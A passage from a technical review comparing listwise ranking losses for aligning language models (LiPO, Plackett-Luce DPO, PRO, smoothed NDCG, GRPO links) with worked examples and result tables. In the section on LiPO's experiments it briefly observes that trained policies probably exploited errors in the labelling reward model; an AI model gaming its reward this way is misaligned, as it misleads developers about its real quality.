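*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts the Plackett-Luce version to allow for errors in a given list's ranking. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) adapts it to partial orders by using the total probability of the rankings that fit the known comparisons. This gives ordinary DPO when only one comparison is known and the Plackett-Luce loss when the whole order is known.

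*Beyond Pairs* (2026) uses a simpler substitute for the exact likelihood, which compares each response with all the responses ranked below it in a single softmax. It leaves out comparisons between tied responses, as Zhu and Klabjan's method for web search does.

### LiPO brings in the search losses

LiPO is the clearest case of borrowing from web search in this field. Liu's coauthors included Zhen Qin and Xuanhui Wang, who had worked on the LambdaLoss papers at Google, and the team computed its losses with RAX, an open-source learning-to-rank library. Liu and colleagues say they are the first to connect language model alignment explicitly with the learning-to-rank literature. Stiennon and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues had already made the connection for reward models, so LiPO's new step is to extend it to losses that train the policy directly.

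The framework uses the log-ratio as the score, so each ranking loss becomes a method for training a policy. Several of these methods already existed under other names. The last column shows the value of each loss on the running example, with the pairwise losses summed over all six pairs.

| Ranking loss | Known in search from | Method for language models | Loss for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | RankNet | DPO | 2.24 |
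| Pairwise hinge | RankSVM | Normalized SLiC | 2.00 |
| Plackett-Luce likelihood | ListMLE | Plackett-Luce DPO | 1.92 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | ListNet | Noise-contrastive alignment (NCE) | 1.27 |
| Lambda-weighted logistic | LambdaRank, LambdaLoss | LiPO-λ | 2.59 |

The first two matches are exact only for lists of two responses. The SLiC match also applies to a later version of that method, which divides by the reference model's probabilities and drops the original's extra regularization term.

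LiPO's softmax loss differs slightly from ListNet's original, which applied a softmax to the labels to get target probabilities. Liu and colleagues instead divide each label by the sum of the labels, so labels of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become targets of 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%.

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to search. Amazon's product search starts from a shared ranking model and must adapt it to extra goals for particular groups of queries. *COS-DPO* replaces the log-ratio with the difference between the new ranker's score and the old one's, multiplies it by β, and trains with a ListNet loss. With one preferred item out of two, this is the DPO loss. Because the loss depends only on β times the change in score, the best change with β = 2 is half the best change with β = 1. Engineers can therefore make the ranker more or less conservative after training by mixing the old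 and new scores.

### PRO is not quite Plackett-Luce DPO

Liu and colleagues also list Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) as equivalent to Plackett-Luce DPO and give the two a single row in their results. However, their proof compares the ListMLE loss only with the formula of Rafailov and colleagues, and PRO's published loss differs from that formula.

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) start from InfoNCE, a loss that trains a model to pick one correct item out of several. They apply it to the best response against all the others, then drop that response and repeat with the rest. The result is the same product of softmaxes as in the Plackett-Luce model, a resemblance they mention only afterwards and describe as surprising.

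Their score is the average log-probability per token, with no reference model:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

DPO and PRO score responses on very different scales. The better of two responses needs a score two points higher than the other's to have an 88% chance of winning. In DPO with β = 0.1 and responses of 200 tokens, a change of 0.1 per token in the log-probability gap is enough. In PRO, the gap itself has to be 2 per token, so the better response's tokens must be about 7.4 times as probable on average. PRO's loss therefore continues to widen the gap on pairs where DPO's loss would have little further effect.

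Song and colleagues also add ordinary fine-tuning on the best response, with a weight of 0.05(*K* − 1)², which is 0.05 for two responses and 0.45 for four. The loss has no reference model, so this term keeps the policy's text fluent.

An optional third change uses rewards from a separate reward model. At each stage, it multiplies each rejected response's score by the gap between its reward and that of the correct choice, and multiplies the correct choice's score by the largest of those gaps. This is meant to penalize much worse responses more than slightly worse ones.

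The formula as printed can do the opposite, because it multiplies the scores by different amounts, so adding the same constant to every score changes the result. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each has a score (its average log-probability) of −1. At the first stage, the exponents are −3, −1, −2 and −3. B's reward is the closest to A's, yet B gets the strongest downward push, at 0.61, against 0.45 for C and 0.25 for D. If all four scores were 0, the pushes on B, C and D would be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, as intended.

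PRO has no reference model, so the derivation of DPO does not apply to it, and minimizing its loss is not guaranteed to produce the best policy under the KL penalty. Later researchers have tested PRO and Plackett-Luce DPO as separate methods, and it is safer to interpret results for the two separately.

### The lambda-weighted loss

LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, multiplies each DPO term by a lambda weight. Suppose responses *i* and *j* have gains $G_i$ and $G_j$ and discounts $D_i$ and $D_j$, where a higher position has a smaller *D*. Together they contribute $G_i/D_i + G_j/D_j$ to DCG. If they swapped places, they would contribute $G_i/D_j + G_j/D_i$. The size of the difference is the weight:

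$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \left| \frac{1}{D_i} - \frac{1}{D_j} \right|, \qquad L = \sum_{i \text{ above } j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The positions come from sorting the responses by their current log-ratios, and the gain for a label ψ is $2^{\psi} - 1$. With labels 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weights and pushes for the running example are the same as LambdaRank's (apart from the factor β), and the pair A and B accounts for 75% of the loss.

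LiPO uses labels between 0 and 1 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which makes the weights much more even. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and had a reward model estimate the probability that each would beat each of the others. A response's label is its average win probability, counting a comparison with itself as one half. If only a ranking is available, every win counts as 1 and every loss as 0, so A, B, C and D get labels of 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125.

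| Pair | Gain difference, labels 3 to 0 | Gain difference, win-rate labels | Discount difference | Push, win-rate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 0.292 | 0.369 | 0.079 |
| A, C | 6 | 0.537 | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| A, D | 7 | 0.744 | 0.200 | 0.018 |
| B, C | 2 | 0.245 | 0.500 | 0.015 |
| B, D | 3 | 0.452 | 0.569 | 0.012 |
| C, D | 1 | 0.206 | 0.069 | 0.004 |

The gain difference between A and B is four times that between C and D with search-style grades, but only 1.4 times with win rates, because $2^{\psi}$ is nearly linear between 0 and 1. The push on A and B is now about 20 times the push on C and D, down from 58 times. In total, A goes up by 0.115, while B, C and D go down by 0.052, 0.030 and 0.034. D now goes down slightly more than C, so the update no longer narrows the gap between them as LambdaRank's did.

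At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is 0 and all the responses tie. The first lambda weights therefore depend on how the software breaks ties. A search ranker with random initial weights also starts with a meaningless order, but the policy already assigns some responses higher probabilities than others, and dividing by the reference probabilities cancels those differences.

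### What label values add

Like ListMLE in search, DPO and its Plackett-Luce version ignore how far apart the labels are. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two lists of three responses, one labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The reward model's labels clearly separate the best and worst responses in the first list but barely separate them in the second. Yet if the model being trained scores all three responses equally, the Plackett-Luce loss is log 6 ≈ 1.79 for both lists.

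The gain difference between the top two responses is 0.572 in the first list and 0.0098 in the second. Between the bottom two, it is 0.407 and 0.0098. With the same scores, the lambda-weighted loss therefore gives pairs in the first list 42 to 58 times more weight. Near-ties have little influence on training, and exact ties have none.

A small weight on a pair of near-equal responses makes their scores move apart more slowly, but doesn't limit how far apart they can get. Even when the win probability is 51%, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. RankNet allows targets between 0 and 1, which would set a limit. With a target of 0.51, the loss is lowest when one score leads the other by 0.04 points. LiPO's reward model produces the probabilities needed for such targets, but LiPO's pairwise losses reduce them to an order.

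The softmax loss does limit the gaps, and the limits are tight with win-rate labels. The labels for A, B, C and D become targets of 43.8%, 31.3%, 18.8% and 6.3%, while the model's probabilities are 23.7%, 64.4%, 8.7% and 3.2%. The loss pushes B down by 0.33 and raises the other three, including D, the worst response, because their probabilities are below their targets.

### Smoothing NDCG itself

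LambdaRank specifies gradients by hand because NDCG has no useful gradient. A more direct approach is to replace sorting with a smooth approximation, so that NDCG changes slightly whenever a score does. Two papers from October 2024 applied this to language models, again using methods from the ranking literature.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, describe two approximations. The simpler one, ApproxNDCG, estimates a response's position by counting the responses ahead of it, using a sigmoid in place of a yes-or-no answer:

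$$\text{position}(j) \approx 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{sigmoid}\left(\alpha (s_i - s_j)\right)$$

With α = 1, the running example has estimated positions of 2.12 for A, 1.44 for B, 2.88 for C and 3.56 for D. Putting these into the NDCG formula gives 0.757, compared with a true value of 0.843. If A's score rises from 1 to 1.9, true NDCG stays the same but the smooth version rises to 0.800, so it provides a nonzero gradient for gradient descent to use.

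A larger α makes the positions more accurate but weakens the training signal. Zhao and colleagues set it to 25, which makes the positions in this example correct to ten decimal places. But the slope is then almost zero, so training would barely correct the order of A and B. This isn't a problem at the start of training, because every log-ratio is 0, but a pair whose log-ratios later move far apart in the wrong order could stay in that order.

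Zhao and colleagues' main method uses NeuralSort, which builds a table with a row for each position and a column for each response. Each row is a softmax that gives every response a share of that position. At a temperature of 1, the first row in the running example gives B 72%, A 27% and C 1%. The estimated gain in first position is the average of their gains (3, 7 and 1) weighted by these shares, or 4.03. Each row adds up to 1, but A's column adds up to 1.06 and B's to only 0.94, which would count A's gain too heavily. The method fixes this with Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales rows and columns in turn until both add up to 1.

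*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) avoids the rescaling by using a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbors. For four responses, the network compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then the second with the third, and then repeats both steps. An ordinary sorting network either swaps two neighbors or leaves them in place, while the smooth version swaps them partially, by an amount that depends on the gap in their scores. With a steepness of 1, A and B are 94% swapped. Each partial swap keeps both rows and columns adding up to 1. The amount of swapping approaches 100% slowly as the gap grows, so pairs that are far out of order keep more of their gradient than they would under a sigmoid.

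Zhou and colleagues also drop the log-ratio. They argue that the policy can give a preferred response a much higher probability than the reference model does and still rarely generate it. They score each response by its average log-probability per token, as PRO does, and add a bonus for each place further down the correct ranking. A better response's average log-probability therefore has to exceed a worse one's by a margin that grows with the distance in rank, similar to BRIO's. A running average of past log-probabilities at each rank adjusts the margin during training. As with PRO, scoring without the reference model loses the connection to the KL-penalized objective.

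### The link to reinforcement learning on groups

DPO was designed to avoid reinforcement learning, but two 2026 papers show that list losses are closely related to some popular reinforcement learning methods. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers often use on tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the current policy and gives each a reward. It subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result, called the advantage, to raise or lower that response's probability.

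The similarity is easiest to see when all the scores are equal, as they are before the first update. Suppose a response's reward is the number of others it beats, so A, B, C and D get 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the push on each response before any overall scaling.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
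| Plackett-Luce DPO | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| Softmax with targets from the rewards | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.22 |

The first two rows match for a group of any size. When all responses have equal scores, each win pushes a response up by one half and each loss pushes it down by one half. A response that beats *n* of the *K* − 1 others therefore gets a total push of *n* − (*K* − 1)/2, which is its reward minus the group average. The methods differ after the first update because DPO's pushes shrink as the responses move into the right order, while GRPO's advantages for a group stay fixed.

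In *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) connect GRPO with the last row. Citing ListNet, they define a softmax distribution over the sampled responses, where each response's score is the log-ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced the samples. They prove that the first GRPO step after sampling is a step towards a target distribution, the softmax of the rewards divided by a temperature. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards sets that temperature. For rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the target probabilities are 61%, 25%, 10% and 4%.

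GRPO moves directly toward the target only at that first step. Qu and colleagues replace its fixed advantages with the gradient of a divergence between the current distribution and the target. In one version, the update for each response is its target probability minus its current probability, which is ListNet's gradient. This difference shrinks to zero as the policy reaches the target. With a temperature of 1, B's probability falls slightly even though its reward is above average, because its target of 23.7% is just below its current 25%.

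Unlike LiPO, this method samples new responses from the policy throughout training and measures log-ratios against the latest sampling policy instead of a fixed reference model. Its rewards are typically 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues consider the softmax loss best suited to sparse labels like these but poorly suited to the dense labels in their own experiments.

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive both families from one starting point. They ask which policy is most likely to have produced a group of responses, given some information about which ones are better, with a penalty for leaving the previous policy. If the information is a ranking with Plackett-Luce probabilities, a group of two gives DPO. If it is only the identity of a preferred response, with softmax probabilities based on the rewards, each response's coefficient is its reward minus a shared baseline:

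$$r_n - \log \sum_{k} e^{r_k} \ \le\ r_n - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} r_k$$

The right-hand side is GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. In the running example, the baseline falls from 3.44 to the plain average of 1.5. GRPO therefore follows an upper bound on this objective, and as de Vries and colleagues note, raising that bound doesn't guarantee that the objective itself goes up. GRPO's link to the softmax choice is thus an approximation, unlike the link between DPO and Plackett-Luce, which is an identity.

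The approximation helps when rewards are noisy. GRPO averages the rewards, so the noise cancels out over many samples. A method based on comparisons uses only which response won, and noise makes every response look more average than it is. Under a normal distribution, if the noise in a response's reward is as large as the spread of rewards across responses, DPO treats a response that is two points below average as only 1.4 points below. The same effect makes a good but unpredictable response look worse. However, comparisons protect against extreme values. In a test with simulated rewards that were occasionally enormous, GRPO failed to find the best option, while the methods based on comparisons remained stable.

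## Do listwise losses train better language models?

Experiments on listwise training often both increase the number of responses per prompt and replace DPO's loss with one that uses the whole list. Separating the two effects requires three versions of the policy: one trained with DPO on a single pair per prompt, one trained with DPO on all the pairs from a longer list, and one trained with a listwise loss on that same list. In the experiments that allow this comparison, the extra responses always improve results. Switching from DPO on all pairs to the Plackett-Luce loss gives no gain on average, while adding lambda weights gives a gain of about two percentage points.

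### LiPO's comparison on lists of eight

Liu and colleagues compared seven losses on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in conversations as a helpful assistant. The policy was T5, a Google language model, with 770 million parameters. It generated eight responses to each prompt, and a second T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, labelled them by comparing every pair. On held-out comparisons, the labelling model agreed with people 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for conversations.

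The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the trained policy's response beat a reference response, first according to the labelling model and then according to PaLM 2, a larger Google model.

| Loss | Reddit, labelling model | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Conversations, labelling model | Conversations, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (pointwise) | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Softmax (as in ListNet) | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
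| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.2 |
| LiPO-λ (lambda weights) | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The 95% intervals extend about one point either way. We would expect that width from sampling 6,000 to 9,000 test prompts alone, so the intervals don't seem to include variation between training runs.

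The softmax loss did much worse than any pairwise loss, so using the whole list is not enough by itself. This is probably because win-rate labels limit how far the softmax loss separates the responses. In a list of eight, a response that beats all seven others gets a target of only 23%, compared with 12.5% for an average response.

The two judges' win rates also differ widely on conversations. All-pairs DPO beat the reference 91% of the time under the labelling model, but only 45% of the time under PaLM 2. Training probably exploited errors in the labelling model, so the PaLM 2 columns are safer for comparing losses.

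### Do more responses per prompt help?

Zhao et al. and Zhou et al., who proposed the smoothed versions of NDCG, both tested DPO on one pair and DPO on all pairs. Both groups used lists of eight responses labeled by a reward model.

| Experiment | Policy | One pair | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 57.1 | 58.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion | 67.4 | 78.3 |
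| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion | 28.3 | 33.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 47.6 | 56.2 |

The first two rows show win rates against the policy before preference training, averaged over four tests. The other two show win rates against the better response in the dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates were higher with more responses in all four comparisons, by between 1.6 and 10.9 points.

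The gain doesn't require every pair. When training on a single pair, Zhao and colleagues paired the best response with the worst. When they instead paired the best response with each of the other seven, the Mistral policy scored 79.2, slightly higher than with all 28 pairs. They suggest that a very poor response can be too easy to reject, and that training against several responses reduces this risk.

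Processing eight responses also takes about four times as much computation as processing two, so a developer could use the same computation to train on single pairs from four times as many prompts. Zhao and colleagues kept the batch size the same for all methods and did not compensate for this difference. The choice of loss hardly affects computation time. In Zhou and colleagues' timings on lists of eight, computing the loss took between 0.25 and 0.33 seconds for every method they listed.

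In LiPO's tests of different list sizes, most losses worked better with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew.

### Listwise losses against all pairs

The next table shows how many points each of two alternatives gained or lost on the same lists, compared with DPO on all pairs. For LiPO, it uses PaLM 2's judgments. The other rows use the same measures as the previous table.

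| Experiment | Plackett-Luce DPO | Lambda weights |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Reddit, 0.77 billion | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, conversations, 0.77 billion | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Reddit, 11 billion | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, conversations, 11 billion | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 0.5 billion | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 7 billion | +1.1 | +2.5 |
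| Zhou and colleagues, 0.5 billion | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 1.8 billion | −1.1 | +6.8 |
| Average | −0.1 | +2.2 |

Plackett-Luce wins about as often as it loses. This is expected, because splitting a ranking of eight into all its pairs keeps almost 90% of the information, so any real difference should be small. Lambda weights are ahead in every row, though often by less than the margin of error.

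The results for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy depend heavily on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions but counts for a quarter of Zhao and colleagues' four-test average. Without it, Plackett-Luce goes from 1.1 points ahead of all pairs to 0.2 behind, and the lambda weights' lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.8.

Other differences between losses can easily be mistaken for an effect of the list. Zhou and colleagues also tested PRO, which scores responses without a reference model. On the 1.8-billion-parameter policy, PRO won 37.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for Plackett-Luce DPO. That gap is larger than any in the table above, although both losses treat the list in the same way.

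PRO came out ahead when Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on programming questions in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025). They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on answers from the StackExchange forums and used their own metric, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well the model matched users' preferences.

| Method | Loss on the list | Score |
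|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO | Pairs | 0.250 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | Whole list | 0.257 |
| PRO | Whole list | 0.303 |
| RRHF | Pairs | 0.330 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that listwise ranking works better than pairwise comparison, and they count RRHF, which had the highest score of the four methods, as listwise. But RRHF's ranking loss is a sum over pairs. RRHF and PRO also both score responses by average log-probability and add ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer. Either feature could explain why they beat both forms of DPO.

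*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* tests newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on lists of four responses. It measures how well the trained policy's scores rank existing responses, not how well the policy writes. With Plackett-Luce, the 8-billion-parameter policy ordered about 68% of pairs correctly, against 66% with DPO. For the smaller policy, DPO scored half a point higher. The DPO baseline learned from one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, so the larger model's gain could come from the extra responses. The paper also reports two results for one of its settings, and the difference of about one point between them gives a rough idea of how much chance affects these figures.

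Longer lists helped more when the labels were wrong. In one test, the researchers moved a lower-ranked response to the top of every training list. DPO then ranked new responses barely better than chance, at 52%, while Plackett-Luce reached 55%. A wrong winner spoils the only comparison DPO trains on, whereas a list of four still contains the correct order of the other three.

### How strong is the evidence for lambda weights?

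LiPO's most striking result comes from a human evaluation. For each prompt, three raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the responses of three trained policies side by side, chose the best and rated each from 1 to 5. In some cases, the raters expressed no preference or did not reach a majority.

| Test | DPO, all pairs | Plackett-Luce DPO | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, small policy: chosen as best | 19% | 16% | 40% |
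| Reddit, small policy: average rating | 3.63 | 3.67 | 3.80 |
| Conversations, small policy: chosen as best | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Conversations, small policy: average rating | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| Reddit, 11-billion policy: chosen as best | 25% | 19% | 27% |
| Reddit, 11-billion policy: average rating | 3.86 | 3.81 | 3.90 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 40% and 19%. The 50 raters on that test judged a median of 24.5 prompts each, which suggests about 400 prompts in total. But a three-way vote can exaggerate a preference. If the models trained with the two forms of DPO often wrote nearly identical summaries, raters who liked that kind of summary would have split their votes between them, a situation in which Luce's choice axiom fails. Vote splitting doesn't affect the ratings, where LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO by only 0.17 points on the five-point scale.

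With the 11-billion-parameter policy, the human preference for LiPO-λ over all-pairs DPO fell from 21 points to 2. In PaLM 2's judgments, by contrast, LiPO-λ's advantage stayed about the same on Reddit, though it fell from 3.1 points to 1.0 on conversations. The experiments discussed here used no larger policy, so they don't show whether the advantage persists in today's much larger models.

LiPO's main experiment used the same model to label the training responses, choose which checkpoint of each policy to keep, and serve as one of the judges. This could favor LiPO-λ, because its weights use the label values while DPO and Plackett-Luce use only their order. A closer fit to the labels would produce a higher score from the same model even if the responses were no better. But judgments from PaLM 2, which was not used for labelling, also favor LiPO-λ, so this overlap can't fully explain its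 advantage.

Human rankings allow a cleaner test, and Liu and colleagues ran one on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked the replies. They kept prompts with exactly three ranked replies, which left 2,600 for training and 155 for testing. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of the time against the reference, all-pairs DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. LiPO-λ's 1.6-point lead over DPO amounts to two or three of the 155 test prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the result is compatible with no difference.

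The choice of β, the strength of the KL penalty, may also have favored one method. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.05 for every loss. Zhao and colleagues varied it for their smaller policy. At 0.05, their smoothed-NDCG method beat all-pairs DPO by 1.8 points according to one reward model, but the lead shrank to 0.4 at 0.1, where both methods did better. Fixing β can therefore produce most of a lead the size of the one LiPO reports.

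There are still two reasons to take the lambda weights seriously. Zhao and Zhou used LiPO's loss as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little reason to tune it favorably, but it still beat all-pairs DPO. LiPO's lead with the 1.8-billion-parameter policy, 63.0% against 56.2%, is also larger than the reported error ranges of 2.6 and 1.6 points combined.

Liu and colleagues also tested which part of the weight matters. One version kept only the difference in gain, which makes the loss purely pairwise but still uses the label values. Another kept only the difference in discount. The full weight worked best on both tasks, so using positions in the list seems to help beyond using the label values alone.

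### Does smoothing NDCG work better?

Zhao and colleagues built their training lists from UltraFeedback, a public data set with four responses per prompt, and added responses from a newer model. They tested eight losses on the Mistral policy. The table gives the average of their four tests.

| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 67.38 |
| Smoothed NDCG (ApproxNDCG) | 77.50 |
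| DPO, all pairs | 78.25 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 79.23 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 79.28 |
| Plackett-Luce (ListMLE) | 79.35 |
| Lambda weights | 80.71 |
| Smoothed NDCG (NeuralSort) | 80.85 |

The new method, in the last row, scores 0.14 points higher than the lambda weights, but each won two of the four tests, so the experiment shows no real difference between them. Moving from one pair to all pairs gained 10.9 points, while the best listwise loss added only another 2.6.

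The new method had a clearer lead with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, averaging 60.2, compared with 59.7 for the pairwise hinge loss, 58.8 for the lambda weights and 58.2 for Plackett-Luce.

Zhao and colleagues found that a closer approximation of NDCG worked worse, which suggests that optimizing NDCG is not the reason for the gain. They suggest that the closer version has more flat stretches and penalizes good responses whose labels are almost the same. One of the four judges was also the reward model that labelled the training data. This overlap did not favor the new method over training on all pairs with Mistral, where the new method scored 83.1 and all pairs scored 83.3.

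Zhou and colleagues report a larger advantage for their version. With GPT-4 as judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with their method beat the dataset's preferred response 42.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for LiPO-λ. But their method also replaces the log-ratio score. When they restored log-ratios, the win rate fell to 38.3%, so 4.5 of the 7.2 points came from the new score. With a reward model as judge, the log-ratio version won 53.9% of the time and LiPO-λ 53.7%, so the smoothed loss made almost no difference by that measure.

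The new score also improved other methods. It raised PiRank, another smoothed ranking loss, from 26.1% to 42.4%, about the same as Zhou and colleagues' full method. The listwise methods they tested also beat DPO with only two responses per prompt. They present this as an advantage of listwise training, but a list of two is a pair, so the advantage must come from something else, such as the score, the use of label values or the settings.

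### Training on fresh samples

The experiments so far keep the responses fixed while the policy changes. Another approach is to sample new responses from the current policy in every round and rank them with a reward model. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared losses over three such rounds. The table gives win rates on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for response length.

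| Loss, as the paper names it | New responses per prompt | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 2 | 41.4 | 36.4 |
| Contrastive | 4 | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| ListMLE | 4 | 49.8 | 38.0 |
| LambdaRank | 4 | 43.8 | 40.3 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that listwise losses generally work better than pairwise ones, but their pairwise method used two responses in each round while the others used four. Their "LambdaRank" formula has no lambda weights and is a plain sum of DPO losses over pairs, so the last two rows compare Plackett-Luce with a pairwise loss on the same number of responses. Plackett-Luce was 6.0 points better for Gemma and 2.3 points worse for Mistral. With an open-weight judge, it was likewise 4.3 points better for Gemma and 3.1 points worse for Mistral.

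The ranking of the losses also changed with the reward model. A larger experiment started from the base version of Mistral and sampled ten responses per prompt. With one reward model, the sum over pairs had a higher win rate than Plackett-Luce, at 34.9% to 31.1%. With a stronger one, Plackett-Luce was slightly ahead, at 36.6% to 35.8%, and the contrastive loss, which compares the best response with several bad ones in a single softmax, beat both with 41.5%. Changing the reward model raised the contrastive loss's win rate by 9.9 points, more than switching between any of these three losses did.

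In that experiment, pairwise DPO reached only 18.9% with the first reward model. It again used two responses per prompt, while the other losses used the best and worst of ten. In a separate test on Gemma, Jin and colleagues gave DPO a wider choice of responses. They still sampled two per round, but trained on the best and worst from all rounds so far. DPO's unadjusted win rate rose from 66.6% to 72.5%, level with the contrastive loss on four new responses per round (72.4%). Its length-adjusted win rate rose by only one point, to 56.0%, and stayed below the contrastive loss's 60.4%.

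*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* also trained Qwen3 on fresh samples, where longer lists brought no reliable benefit. The comparison below is between DPO on two responses and Plackett-Luce on four.

| Measure | 0.6 billion: pairs / lists | 8 billion: pairs / lists |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the starting model, according to the reward model | 61.7% / 61.7% | 67.2% / 65.6% |
| Beats the dataset's preferred response, according to GPT-4 | 7.8% / 5.9% | 25.0% / 23.8% |

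The reward model's percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, which would give standard errors of about 3 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a small gain, but it should have shown one as large as Zhao and colleagues got from extra responses in their Mistral test.

The researchers attribute the lack of gain to the reward model, which has to make finer distinctions when it ranks four responses instead of two. To correct for ranking errors, they mix in the loss for the least favorable possible ranking. With a 5% weight on that ranking, the 8-billion-parameter policy beat its starting model 71.9% of the time when trained on lists of four and 69.5% when trained on pairs. This difference is still smaller than the standard error.

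## Which assumptions of search ranking fail for language models?

LiPO borrowed losses that search researchers designed for a reader who scans a page of results, but a chatbot usually shows a single response. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. The responses in a training list are often near-copies of each other, and the people who rank them may want different things.

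### One response instead of a page

NDCG discounts lower positions because searchers give them less attention. *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (2007) reports wide agreement that this is a good model of how people judge a search engine. A chatbot user, however, sees only one response. The search measure closest to this case is Winner Takes All, which is 1 if the item in first place has the best label and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the model puts B first, so Winner Takes All is 0, but NDCG is 0.843. More than half of that NDCG score comes from A in second place, which the user would never see.

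In search, the result ranked first is the one users are most likely to see. This doesn't hold in LiPO, which sorts responses by log-ratio and so ranks first the response whose probability has grown most relative to the reference model. A response that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand outranks one that rises from 10% to 50%, although users are 500 times as likely to see the second.

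A better reason than reading habits to emphasize the best responses is that the best policy under the KL penalty produces high-scoring responses much more often than low-scoring ones, because it weights each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the reference model gives each a probability of 25%, and β = 1. If the reward model swaps the scores of A and B, the policy's average true reward falls by 0.407. Swapping C and D lowers it by 0.055, about a seventh as much. With β = 0.5, the first swap reduces the average reward about 55 times as much as the second. The right emphasis therefore depends on the strength of the KL penalty, which NDCG's discount doesn't include.

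The harm from a ranking error also depends on how bad the worst responses are. A terrible page in tenth place does little harm, but when a policy samples a terrible response, the user receives it as the whole answer. If D's true reward were −100, exchanging C and D would lower the expected reward by 5.5, far more than exchanging A and B would.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) provides some evidence for focusing on the top. Its theoretical analysis suggests that accuracy among high-reward responses is the critical factor for reinforcement learning. Its experiments used rewards based on written scoring criteria, which were refined by comparing pairs of responses. Using four pairs of excellent responses raised agreement with a reference judge from 40.3% to 49.2% in the high-reward region, compared with 66.2% to 68.9% in the low-reward region. The gains in the high-reward region coincided with better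 policies after training. This supports collecting more comparisons between excellent responses, which is a different remedy from discounting positions.

LiPO's ablation supported keeping the discount, but the discount's exact shape may not matter much. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), which ranks responses across languages, tested several weights from the LambdaLoss framework. It found that either LambdaRank's weight or the NDCG-Loss2 weight could be enough on its own, even though NDCG-Loss2 puts much less emphasis on the top of the ranking.

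### The size of the reward

Multiplying all of a search engine's scores by ten doesn't change its results, because they depend only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, the weight of the KL penalty. Developers can correct for a uniform change of scale by adjusting β, but not for gaps between rewards that are too large in some places and too small in others.

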